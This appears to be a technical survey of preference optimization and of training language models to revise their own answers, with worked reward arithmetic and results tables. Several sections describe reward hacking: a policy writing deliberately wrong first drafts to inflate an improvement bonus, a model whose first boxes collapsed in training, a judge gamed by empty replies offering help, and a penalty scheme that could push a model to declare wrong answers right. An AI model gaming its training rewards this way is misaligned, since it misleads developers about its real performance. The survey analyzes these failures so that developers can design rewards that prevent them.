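Each average is an answer's chance of beating a random answer from the data. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, maximises this average minus a KL penalty. When the data is skewed, most opponents are $y_1$, a weak answer that $y_0$ beats easily, so $y_0$ overtakes $y_2$. DPO makes the same switch because the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the data rank answers by the same average.

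The last column comes from the formula for the best answerer, with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that picks each answer a third of the time. The formula doesn't depend on how often an answer appears in the data, so the column is the same in both cases. In the actual runs, SRPO favored $y_2$ both times, while DPO and IPO switched to $y_0$. SRPO's preference for $y_2$ looks weak only because the penalty is strong, and at $\beta = 0.1$, $y_2$ would get 87%.

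### What "independent of the data" means

This independence holds for the exact solution, which training reaches only if the data cover every relevant pair and the model can fit them all. With finite data, the sampling still affects which comparisons the model learns well. The even dataset contains about 2,200 comparisons between $y_0$ and $y_2$, and the skewed one about 450, so the standard error on the 70% figure rises from 1.0 to 2.2 points. If the skewed dataset had 100 pairs instead of 10,000, only four or five would compare the two best answers.

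The problem is much worse for language, because hardly any answer appears twice. The model has to predict most preferences from similar pairs, and it will predict badly for kinds of answer that are missing from the data.

The solution also depends on the starting model, which matters because preference data often come from a similar model. Suppose the starting model has the skew, writing $y_1$ 70% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, SRPO's best answerer then also gives $y_0$ a higher probability than $y_2$, 20% versus 18%. This happens because a strong penalty keeps the improver close to the starting model, which favors answers that beat what the starting model usually writes. A weaker penalty lets the improver choose the strongest competing answer, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the answerer again favors $y_2$, with a probability of 81%. SRPO therefore replaces a dependence on the data with a dependence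 on the starting model, which only a small $\beta$ weakens.

### Summaries and harder prompts

For the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. They tested it on Reddit posts and on XSum, a collection of news articles. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 1,024 texts from each source with human-written ones. The model revised its own summaries repeatedly, each time reading only the latest version.

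| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO's lead over DPO on XSum (points) | 10.5 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

After five revisions, SRPO's summaries beat the human ones 90% of the time. On Reddit posts, where training and test data match, the gap between methods was smaller, and SRPO peaked at four revisions.

SRPO had more than two thirds of its final lead over DPO before any revision. That fits the claim that SRPO's answerer handles unfamiliar material better, but DPO ran with settings copied from an earlier paper, so tuning may explain some of the early lead. The changes from one revision to the next are mostly too small to distinguish from noise, though the total rise of almost 5 points over five revisions is probably real.

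The human summaries are also an awkward baseline. They stay the same throughout, so the test doesn't measure whether a revision is better than the version before it. In the paper's printed XSum examples, the human summaries are single sentences, and SRPO's summaries contain more detail. GPT-4 tends to prefer detail, and the reported win rates aren't corrected for length.

Revising did not improve the answers of the models trained with DPO and IPO, but these models weren't trained to revise. In most of the printed examples, their revisions are word-for-word copies of the first attempt. The comparison shows that a prompt alone didn't make these models good at revising, but it doesn't show whether SRPO is better than other ways of training a model to revise, such as PIT.

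A second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and the 500 difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, this time with settings tuned for every method. SRPO reached its best result, a 56% win rate against Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after one revision. Further revisions made every method worse. GPT-4o also compared SRPO directly with its rivals, which included two variants of DPO called RPO and SimPO:

| SRPO's win rate against | First answers | Both revised once |
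|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| RPO | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts the standard error is about 2.2 points, so SRPO's first answers clearly beat only SimPO's. The second column is more impressive but less fair, because the rivals weren't trained to revise and doing so may have damaged their answers. The table doesn't compare SRPO's revised answers with the rivals' unrevised ones, which a developer choosing between the methods would want to see.

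Choi and colleagues also varied the weights of the two losses on the summary task. The improver's loss alone came close to the best result, while the joint loss alone did worse. Combining them helped a little, mostly on XSum. So most of the benefit came from learning to revise, and rather little from the game that motivates the method. Some of the benefit of learning to revise presumably reached the first answers through the shared parameters.

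### Playing against a moving opponent

If SRPO's improver couldn't see the answer it had to beat, the game would become the one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), where two policies answer the same prompt without seeing each other's answers. Training looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. With a KL penalty, this game has exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. The opponent is often a recent copy of the policy itself (self-play) or a blend of that copy and the starting model. The opponent changes whenever the policy does, so training has to keep generating and judging fresh answers. SRPO can use a fixed dataset because its improver has a best reply to every answer, however the answerer changes.

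The two games can also have different solutions when preferences are circular. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy writes each answer a third of the time, while an improver replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that if a user wants A and asks for up to three answers, the Nash policy produces A 70% of the time, while an answer and two revisions always include it. But the user has to recognise A when it appears, because the last revision is no more likely to be A than the first answer was.

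Pásztor and colleagues use the same game as SRPO, but train on newly generated answers, which a judge compares. One model again fills both roles, with a plain instruction to improve the previous answer. They compared their method with RLOO and with Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning, but not with SRPO. The table gives win rates against Nash-MD for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | First answers | Revised answers |
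|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50% | 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 38% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 49% |

At the smallest size, the joint model's first answers were as good as Nash-MD's, and its revisions were better. At the larger sizes, it needed two generations, an answer and a revision, to match what Nash-MD did in one. Pásztor and colleagues think more tuning or longer training would narrow the gap.

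The smallest model learned to improve other models' answers, although it had trained only on its own. Its revisions beat RLOO's original answers 67% of the time and Nash-MD's 60% of the time. When the RLOO model tried to improve Nash-MD's answers, its revisions won only 37% of comparisons, so it usually made the answers worse.

The same judge supplied the training signal and these win rates, and it could rate unhelpful answers highly. It was built from five reward models, two of which gave higher scores to short and simple answers. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its starting model in 85% of comparisons by replying to every prompt with a brief, empty offer to help if the user gave more details.

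A larger run trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated it on outside tests. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate was 8.8% before training, 35.0% for the trained model's first answers and 44.6% for its revisions. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, accuracy fell from 71.7% for first answers to 61.9% for revisions, a kind of decline that a judge of overall quality can miss. The starting model also did worse on IFEval when it revised, possibly because the longer input made the instructions harder to follow.

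### Learning both jobs without the game

The ablation of SRPO suggests a simpler recipe, training the improver with its own loss and the answerer with a standard one. *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding SRPO's improver loss to DPO. After one round of training on existing preference data, the model revised its answers to new prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst versions, which became the training pairs for two further rounds. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with length control on AlpacaEval.

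| Training | AlpacaEval, first answers | AlpacaEval, three revisions | Arena-Hard, first answers | Arena-Hard, three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one round | 17.9% | 18.3% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| ARIES, one round | 19.1% | 28.8% | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| DPO, two more rounds | 34.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 23.7% |
| ARIES, two more rounds | 45.0% | 62.3% | 38.0% | 50.3% |

Learning to revise didn't make the first answers worse. After one round they were about as good as DPO's, and after two more they were clearly better, perhaps because revision had produced better training pairs. When Zeng and colleagues collected pairs by independent sampling instead, the models were weaker. Dropping the DPO loss also lowered results by 6.7 points on first answers and 7.4 on revised ones, so here the model did need a separate loss for answering.

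On the MATH benchmark, the gain from revising shrank as the first answers improved. Three revisions raised accuracy from 32.8% to 45.5% after supervised training, but only from 48.7% to 50.1% at the end of training. The prompt lets the model discard a poor answer and start again, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

Training a model to revise answers can also make it better at answering. In *Learning to Refine*, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only to combine existing solutions also became better at solving problems from scratch.

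Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, rely entirely on this spillover. During training, their model is given the losing answer when it learns to write the winner, and the winner when it learns to avoid the loser. After training, it is given only the prompt, so answering takes no more computation than usual. Adding this method to DPO raised Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 16.3% to 23.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 32.6% to 35.3%. The ordinary DPO models were public checkpoints, whereas Li and colleagues trained the InSPO models themselves, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. They prove that a policy given the other answer can do at least as well as one without it, but the proof doesn't cover removing that answer after training. An equal mix of the InSPO and ordinary DPO losses did better still on Arena-Hard, at 25.7% and 35.5%.

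At least two released models have used these methods. One is a large model from Cohere, where SRPO originated. *Command A* (2025), the report on that model, says SRPO did better than DPO, IPO and another method across its evaluations, but gives no figures for the comparison. The other is *PLM* (2025), a small model for personal devices. The team that developed ARIES used the ARIES revision loss in PLM because open models often got worse when they revised their answers several times.

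## What stops a model from weakening its own first draft?

SRPO's answerer does well when its drafts are hard to improve, but a single policy rewarded for how much its revision improves on its own draft can raise its reward by writing a worse draft. PIT prevents this by taking its drafts from a separate frozen model, but other methods train one policy to write both the draft and the revision.

Suppose a program marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), and write $r_1$ for the draft's score and $r_2$ for the final answer's. The developers reward the final answer and add a bonus for improvement with weight $\alpha$:

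$$R = r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

A wrong draft followed by a right answer earns a reward of $1 + \alpha$, while two right answers earn only 1. With $\alpha = 2$, a policy that can already solve the problem triples its reward by writing a wrong draft first.

The obvious remedy is to reward the draft as well, with some weight $w$:

$$R = r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1) + w\,r_1 = (1+\alpha)\,r_2 + (w - \alpha)\,r_1.$$

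If $w$ is smaller than $\alpha$, a right draft still counts against the policy. The table gives the total reward for $\alpha = 2$.

| Draft | Final answer | $w = 0$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A draft reward with weight $\alpha$ or more removes the incentive to write a bad first draft. At exactly $\alpha$, the draft's score cancels and the total is $(1+\alpha)\,r_2$, the ordinary reward for the final answer on a larger scale. So if the same total trains every token of both answers, the improvement bonus only scales up the final answer's reward and penalizes good drafts, and the draft reward works by cancelling that penalty.

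Even without a draft reward, a wrong draft is a gamble. Suppose the policy always keeps a right draft and fixes a wrong one with probability $p$. A wrong draft then earns $(1+\alpha)\,p$ on average and a right one earns $1 + w$, so the wrong draft pays only if

$$p > \frac{1+w}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and no draft reward, weakening the draft raises the policy's reward only if it fixes more than a third of its wrong drafts. It may well fix fewer than that when the mistakes are unintended, since those are often hard for it to spot. But a policy that can solve a problem could drop a minus sign in the draft and restore it in the revision, and it would fix nearly all mistakes of that kind. Training could therefore look healthy for a while and go wrong only once the policy happens to find mistakes that are easy to undo.

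### Adding up the gains

Some methods let the model revise several times and reward the gain at each step. If every gain and loss counts in full, the rewards add up to the last score minus the first:

$$(r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2) + \dots + (r_n - r_{n-1}) = r_n - r_1.$$

For example, if successive answers score 2, 5, 4 and 9, and each reward is the change in score, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5. They sum to 7, which is the last score minus the first. The scores in between cancel, so the policy gains nothing by manipulating them, but it can still gain by lowering the first score. Rewarding the gains is harmless only when the policy doesn't control the first answer, in which case the first score is an ordinary baseline.

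The cancellation fails if the developers reward gains but ignore losses. Answers that score 8, 2, 8, 2 and 8 would then earn 12 points, while keeping the first answer would earn nothing. Developers can prevent this by comparing each answer with the best one so far instead of the previous one, but the policy can still earn more reward by starting with a weak answer.

### SCoRe

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used an improvement bonus for a different purpose, to teach a model to correct its own answers without outside feedback. The model solved a problem, read an instruction saying there might be an error, and tried again. When they trained the model on its second answer with ordinary reinforcement learning, both answers got better but the gap between them didn't grow. The model had learned to write the best first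 answer it could and then leave it alone. On the training problems, that strategy can earn as much reward as learning to revise.

SCoRe has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first answers close to the starting model's. The model can't increase its reward by getting the problem right straight away, so it has to learn to revise. The same penalty also discourages unusually bad first answers. The second stage rewards both answers and adds the bonus $\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$, with $\alpha = 10$, to the reward for the second.

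Added together, these rewards seem to create a serious problem. The model earns 11 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers. It would earn more on average by making a deliberate mistake if it could fix the mistake more than 18% of the time.

SCoRe avoids this by applying the bonus only to the second answer's tokens. Kumar and colleagues train each answer only on its own reward, so the first answer's tokens receive just $r_1$. The second answer's reward is $11\,r_2 - 10\,r_1$. Since $r_1$ is fixed by the time the model writes the second answer, the last term is a baseline and doesn't change the average update. On average, the bonus only makes the second answer count eleven times as much, relative to both the first answer and the KL penalty. That may help against the habit of never revising, but it doesn't specifically reward improvement.

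Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the first answer's tokens a share of the later reward, discounted by a factor of 0.8, with $\alpha = 1$. The model again learned not to revise. It had no reason to weaken its drafts, because the first answer's tokens then earned

$$r_1 + 0.8\,(2\,r_2 - r_1) = 0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2,$$

which still favours a right draft. With the same discount and $\alpha = 10$, they would have earned $-7\,r_1 + 8.8\,r_2$. A wrong draft followed by a right answer would then be worth 8.8 to the draft, compared with 1.8 for two right answers.

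The main experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now obsolete, and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Supervised, on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
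| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |

First answers were equally accurate with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that it weakened them. The bonus raised the accuracy of second answers by only 1.8 points, or nine problems, which could easily be chance. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy by 3 points.

The paper's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from −11.2 to +4.4. Almost all of it came from the model spoiling fewer right answers. Training cut the share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share where it changed a wrong answer to a right one rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

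Kumar and colleagues trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming problems and tested it on the HumanEval benchmark. SCoRe raised the accuracy of its second answers from 56.7% to 64.6%, while the accuracy of its first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164. The model got better at revising but not at answering the first time, and such a small drop doesn't suggest that it learned to weaken its first answers.

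In some runs, they also gave the policy first answers sampled from the starting model, and found this especially useful when training data was limited. The policy can't weaken these answers because, as in PIT, it doesn't write them.

### A model that did weaken its drafts

In SCoRe, weakened drafts were only a possibility, but Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) saw drafts collapse in training. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct-4B, which reads images and text, to locate parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. In a single response, the model draws a box around the part, criticises that box and draws a final one. The main score is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

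Mehrab and colleagues reward the model for the overlap of both its first and final boxes, and add a bonus for improvement. The model earns the bonus only if its final box beats both its first box and the box produced by SAM3, a separate image-segmentation model. They ran SAM3 on all the training images beforehand, so the model being trained couldn't affect SAM3's scores.

They then trained a version without SAM3, in which the final box only had to beat the first. The overlap of the first box rose early in training and later collapsed towards zero. They concluded that the model had learned to draw bad first boxes to make its improvement look larger. With SAM3 in the reward, the quality of the first boxes held steady.

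The weights in the paper make this result harder to explain than it looks. Write $a$ for the overlap of the first box and $f$ for that of the final one. The two boxes earn $2a$ and $2f$, and without SAM3 the bonus is $2(f-a)$, so the total is

$$2a + 2f + 2(f - a) = 4f.$$

The first box cancels out, as it does when $w = \alpha$, so a bad first box should have earned nothing extra. The ablation may also have dropped the reward for the first box, since Mehrab and colleagues introduce the ablation as a test of both that reward and SAM3. If it kept that reward, the collapse suggests that setting $w$ equal to $\alpha$ isn't enough protection. Once the model can draw a good final box without help from the first, these terms don't stop the first from getting worse. Developers who want good drafts should therefore give them a weight clearly above $\alpha$.

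SAM3 breaks the tie when its overlap $b$ is higher than the first box's. The bonus is then $2(f-b)$, which doesn't depend on the first box, so the model keeps the full reward for improving that box. The table shows the total of these terms when the final box scores 0.8 and SAM3 scores 0.6.

| Overlap of first box | Without SAM3 | With SAM3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
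| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The protection ends once the first box is as good as SAM3's. It is also absent when SAM3 finds nothing, because the baseline is then zero. A strong outside model protects drafts over a wider range of quality but makes the bonus harder to earn.

With the full reward, the model gradually stopped revising. Its corrections helped early in training, but later its first boxes were about as good as its final ones, and it usually left them unchanged. At the end of training, it scored 75.6 on the main test with the full procedure and 75.4 when asked for just one box. A model trained without the critique and the second box scored 74.0. Practice at revising had apparently improved the first answers until they hardly needed revision. SCoRe treats this outcome as a failure because its purpose is to teach correction, but the outcome saves time for a developer who only wants accurate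 boxes.

### Rewarding only the final result

A developer can also drop the improvement bonus and reward only the last answer, as SPIRAL does when it credits a set of first solutions for the final answer they lead to. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared this with a reward for gains between rounds in *Seeing is Improving*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to place text on background images. The model writes the layout as code, is shown the rendered image and revises the layout until it accepts the result or reaches a limit. A reward model judges the design, and a text-recognition program checks that the words are legible.

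In one run, every round earned the score of the final layout. In the other, each round had its own reward:

- The first layout earned its score minus the average for first layouts in the group.
- Each later layout earned twice its gain over the best earlier one.
- The last round earned a fixed amount if the final layout was at least as good as all the earlier ones, and a penalty if it was worse. A further term depended on the number of rounds.

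The two runs improved at a similar rate for about 250 steps. After that, the run with rewards for gains stalled and then got worse, while the other kept improving.

| Reward | Design score, first layout | Design score, final layout | Text accuracy, first layout | Text accuracy, final layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layout only | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| Gains between rounds | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.903 | 0.924 |

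Guo and colleagues describe the late decline as reward hacking, but the first draft didn't collapse. The first layouts in the losing run were only slightly worse than those in the winning run. If every round had been trained on one total reward, the first layout's score would have been added once and subtracted twice, so a weak first layout would have been rewarded. But each round had its own reward, so the first layout got no credit for later gains, just as the first answer in SCoRe gets no credit for the bonus.

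The comparison is also a poor test of rewarding gains in general, because the losing reward had other weaknesses. It gave the same fixed amount for the last round whether the layout was mediocre or excellent, as long as it was no worse than the earlier layouts. As printed, the term for the number of rounds gives a larger bonus to a layout that stops early and falls further short of the group's best. That is probably a sign error in the paper, but if the training code also contained it, the error alone could explain the decline.

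The winning run, which rewarded only the final result, is better evidence. Its first layouts scored 0.54, while a model trained from the same starting point to write only one layout scored 0.41. The drafts had no reward of their own, but they didn't drift as the first boxes did in the experiment without SAM3. Presumably a good first layout made a good final one easier to reach, which was enough to keep the drafts improving. This would be less true of a task where the model can easily discard its draft and start again.

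### Three sets of safeguards

Three other methods from 2026 combine a reward for the final answer with a reward or penalty for the change from the draft. The table shows the reward each gives for fixing a wrong draft and for keeping a right one, with SCoRe's second stage included for comparison. The values are calculated from the published weights for a single revision and exclude the reward for correct formatting.

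| Method | Wrong draft, then fixed | Right draft, still right | What trains the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 11 | 1 | The draft's own score |
| ReflexiCoder | 2.75 | 1.51 | The whole reward |
| Structured Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.0 if left alone, 0.5 if revised | The whole reward |
| ProCrit | 2 | 1 | The draft's own reward |

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, look for bugs and rewrite it, with automatic tests scoring each version. The model gets reward for a final program that passes every test, for improvement at each revision and for improving a lot in few revisions. The reward has no separate term for the first program.

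Jiang and colleagues state that the model earns the most reward by writing a correct program first and then polishing it once. But under their published reward weights, it earns 1.24 points more by writing a program that fails and then repairing it. To remove that advantage, they would need to add a reward of at least 1.24 for a correct first program.

A failed program that stays broken earns −0.25, so a failed first draft has a higher expected reward than a correct one only if the model fixes it more than 59% of the time. If the model repaired its unintentional mistakes less often than that, a correct first program would have earned more on average for most of training.

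The results don't settle whether training made the drafts worse. When asked for a program without the instruction to reflect, the trained model solved 52.2% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark, up from 37.8% before training. But those answers aren't the drafts it writes when instructed to reflect. Jiang and colleagues argue that the drafts are good because the model reflects exactly once on almost every task, but a model that had learned to write a failing draft and then repair it would also reflect once. Running the tests on the drafts would settle the question.

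The ablations removed parts of the reward one at a time. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 52.2% to 39.2% without the term for improvement at each revision, and to 42.4% without the efficiency term. Both terms give the model an incentive to write a weak first draft, yet both made it better at answering in one attempt. This is evidence that the incentive did little harm here, but the ablations don't test a safeguard against it, because no run added a reward for the draft.

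In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026), the model answers a question, judges whether its answer is right, and revises only if it decides the answer is wrong. Two stages of reinforcement learning protect the draft. The first rewards a correct draft and an accurate judgement, and leaves the revision's tokens out of the update. The second trains all the tokens on the correctness of the final answer, with a penalty for every revision. The penalty is 0.1 if the revision fixes a wrong answer, 0.3 if the answer stays wrong, and 0.5 if the draft was already right.

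A wrong draft can therefore earn at most 0.9, while a right draft left alone earns 1.0. The model never gains by failing on purpose, even if it can fix every mistake. The second-stage reward doesn't need a separate term for the draft, because needing a revision already lowers the reward.

However, the penalties can also discourage a model from revising wrong answers. Leaving a wrong answer unchanged gives a reward of 0, while revising it gives 0.9 if the revision works and −0.3 if it doesn't, so revising has a positive expected reward only when the chance of success is above 25%. The format rules require a revision whenever the model judges its draft to be wrong, and the second stage no longer rewards accurate judgements. When the chance of success is below 25%, the model would therefore get a higher expected reward by declaring the wrong answer right.

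Han and colleagues compared their two-stage training with a single stage that rewarded only the correctness of the final answer. The two-stage version did better with all three models. Because it changed both the order of training and the rewards, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties for revision. Guo and colleagues' result points the other way, with rewards for only the final outcome working better. The two studies differ in the task, the details of the rewards and whether the model sees anything new before it revises. In the layout study the model sees a picture of its draft, while in Structured Reasoning it has only its own text.

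*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the draft from the revision most completely. Its system decides whether a picture and its caption are sarcastic. One model drafts an analysis with a verdict, a second model criticises it, and the first model then rewrites it. A draft earns a reward for the right verdict, correct formatting and the critic's rating. A rewrite earns a reward for the right verdict and correct formatting, plus 1 point for fixing a wrong verdict or minus 1 for making a right one wrong.

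Xu and colleagues compare drafts only with other drafts for the same example, and rewrites only with other rewrites of the same draft. The bonus for fixing a verdict therefore doesn't apply to the draft's tokens, so the model gets no direct reward for making its drafts worse. Training on rewrites can still change the drafts, because the same model writes both. Xu and colleagues expect this to improve the drafts, since a model that learns to correct a flaw may also learn to avoid it.

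Nearly all of this design's effect comes from the grouping. For a wrong draft, right rewrites earn 2 and wrong ones earn 0. For a right draft, right rewrites earn 1 and wrong ones earn −1. The gap is 2 points either way, but would be 1 without the bonus and the penalty. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation within each group, which removes that difference in scale. If all the rewrites are correctly formatted, the advantages are the same as if Xu and colleagues had rewarded only the right verdict. The bonus and the penalty matter only when formatting varies, because they make the verdict count for more relative to the format.

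## Which answer should serve as the reference?

A policy can't weaken a reference that it didn't write, but developers still have several places to get one.

| Reference | Cost | What it rewards | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answer | High, since someone must write or check each one | Doing better than a particular person | A capable policy soon wins nearly every time |
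| Sample from the starting model | One extra response per prompt, before training | Improving on where training began | It may become too easy to beat |
| Stronger model's answer | Paid access to that model, or the hardware to run it | Catching up with that model | A weak policy may never win |
| Best answer so far | Storage and repeated judging | Setting new records | A lucky score, or an answer that exploits the judge, becomes the standard |
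| Result without the policy's contribution | One extra run of the system per task | What the policy adds | There is nothing to gain where the system already succeeds |

### How hard should it be to beat?

Suppose a response earns 1 for beating the reference and 0 for losing, and the algorithm compares eight responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does. If all eight win or all eight lose, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If each response independently wins with probability $p$, this happens in a fraction $p^8 + (1-p)^8$ of such groups.

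| Chance of beating the reference | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a reference that the policy beats only 5% of the time also leaves 66% of groups without a signal.

At a 95% win rate, the remaining groups aren't much use either, since 83% of them contain exactly one loss. If every response were better than the reference and the judge were wrong 5% of the time, the win rate would be the same, and the whole training signal would come from the judge's mistakes.

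An average win rate can also hide the problem. If the policy wins 95% of the time on half the prompts and 5% on the rest, the average is 50%, which looks healthy, but two thirds of groups still provide no training signal.

Some of this variation is unavoidable when the reference is a single sample from the starting model. Before training, the reference and the eight responses are nine draws from the same distribution. If the judge ranks them consistently and without ties, the reference has a two in nine chance of being the best or the worst, so 22% of groups have no signal. Using the middle one of three samples as the reference would lower this share to 11%. Using the best of eight would raise it to 50%, and in nearly all of those groups every response would lose.

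A graded reward, such as the estimated chance of beating the reference, still distinguishes between responses that all beat it. But the differences may be tiny, and GRPO enlarges them whether they reflect quality or noise. *RLPR* (2025), which uses a graded reward, removes prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation and reports that this stabilises training.

### References that become too easy

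Human-written answers were the first references, but language models now write better answers than many of them. After five revisions, Choi and colleagues' SRPO model beat human-written summaries of news articles 90% of the time. With a win-or-lose reward, references that weak would leave 43% of groups with no training signal.

Reference answers are also expensive. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, suggest that several references per prompt would make the reward less noisy, but each one adds to the cost. In early tests, they found that an answer to a different prompt with a similar line of reasoning could sometimes serve as the reference, which would let developers reuse existing references.

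Samples from the starting model cost far less, and they don't always become too easy to beat. After a full pass of training with Preference as Reward, Fu and colleagues' policy had a length-corrected win rate of about 71% against the starting model. If that rate held for every prompt, only 6% of groups would be all wins or all losses. Developers can also make these references harder to beat by sampling several answers and keeping a good one, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did when they set the reference score at the 85th percentile. With a win-or-lose reward, 27% of groups would then be all losses at the start of training.

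### References from a stronger model

*R2-Write* trains an 8-billion-parameter model against references chosen for their quality. For each report-writing prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each wrote an answer, and the developers kept the one that scored highest on a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The references for creative writing came from an existing dataset. During training, DeepSeek-V3.1 compared each new answer with the reference and scored it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

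The developers also picked the prompts where the reference outscored a 30-billion-parameter model's answer by the most. The policy still learned, even though this choice seemed likely to make it lose constantly. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with references from GPT-4o in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. Both teams also trained the same policy with a judge that scored each answer alone.

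| Experiment | Before training | Answer scored alone | Answer compared with a strong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Write, Qwen3-8B with PPO | 71.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| R2-Write, Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 71.8 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| Huang, Cheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| Huang, Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 54.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The first two rows are scores on WritingBench, a writing test, and the last two are averages over six measures of chat and writing. Comparison with a strong reference did better in every row. But in Huang, Cheng and colleagues' tests, it raised four of the six measures for both models and lowered the other two, one of which was creative writing.

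The judge in the last column had two advantages. It chose between answers instead of picking a number, and it had a good answer to read. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the second advantage alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10. When the judge read only the question and the answer, the trained model scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a test graded by physicians' criteria. When the judge could also read a reference answer, the trained model scored 31.7%.

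A reference can help a great deal just by showing the judge what a good answer contains. Another run by Huang, Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this. The judge scored each answer alone but had a rubric written for the prompt, and the two policies averaged 40.1 and 67.1, almost the same as with the GPT-4o references. This may also explain why Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from pairwise judging. Their judge compared two answers from the same policy, so neither was a reliable standard for judging the other.

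If the reference is too strong for the policy, developers can supply a winning answer instead of choosing a weaker reference. When nearly every response in a group has lost, Huang, Cheng and colleagues' method, GOLF, prompts the policy to write better versions using its failed attempts and the judge's criticisms. If one of these beats the reference, it replaces a failed response, so the group provides a training signal again. GOLF raised Llama's average from 39.9 to 50.2 and Qwen's from 67.0 to 69.3. Llama, the weaker model, gained more, presumably because it lost to GPT-4o more often. But GOLF also trains the policy to revise and generates more answers, so adding winning answers to these groups may account for only part of the gain.

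R2-Write uses its reference as a gate, too. The main version adds a reward for useful reflection, which counts only if the answer at least ties with the reference. The total is then

$$R = 0.25\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{reflection}},$$

where the reflection term runs from −1 to 1. An answer that loses gets 0. An answer that wins after worthless reflection gets $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, so the policy would have done better to lose. This is probably rare, because the average reflection score on WritingBench was already 0.59 before reinforcement learning. Developers could rule it out by never letting the total for a win or a tie fall below zero.

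### A strong answer as a target

When a judge sees a reference and scores answers from 1 to 10, the reference can easily become something to match rather than something to beat. If the judge would give the reference a 10, a better answer can't score higher, and one that is better because it differs from the reference may score lower.

Turning the reference into a rubric keeps its information without requiring the policy's answers to resemble it. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model read each reference and write a weighted list of criteria for the judge. The table gives HealthBench scores for this and the alternatives.

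| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge scores the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge also reads the reference | 31.7% |
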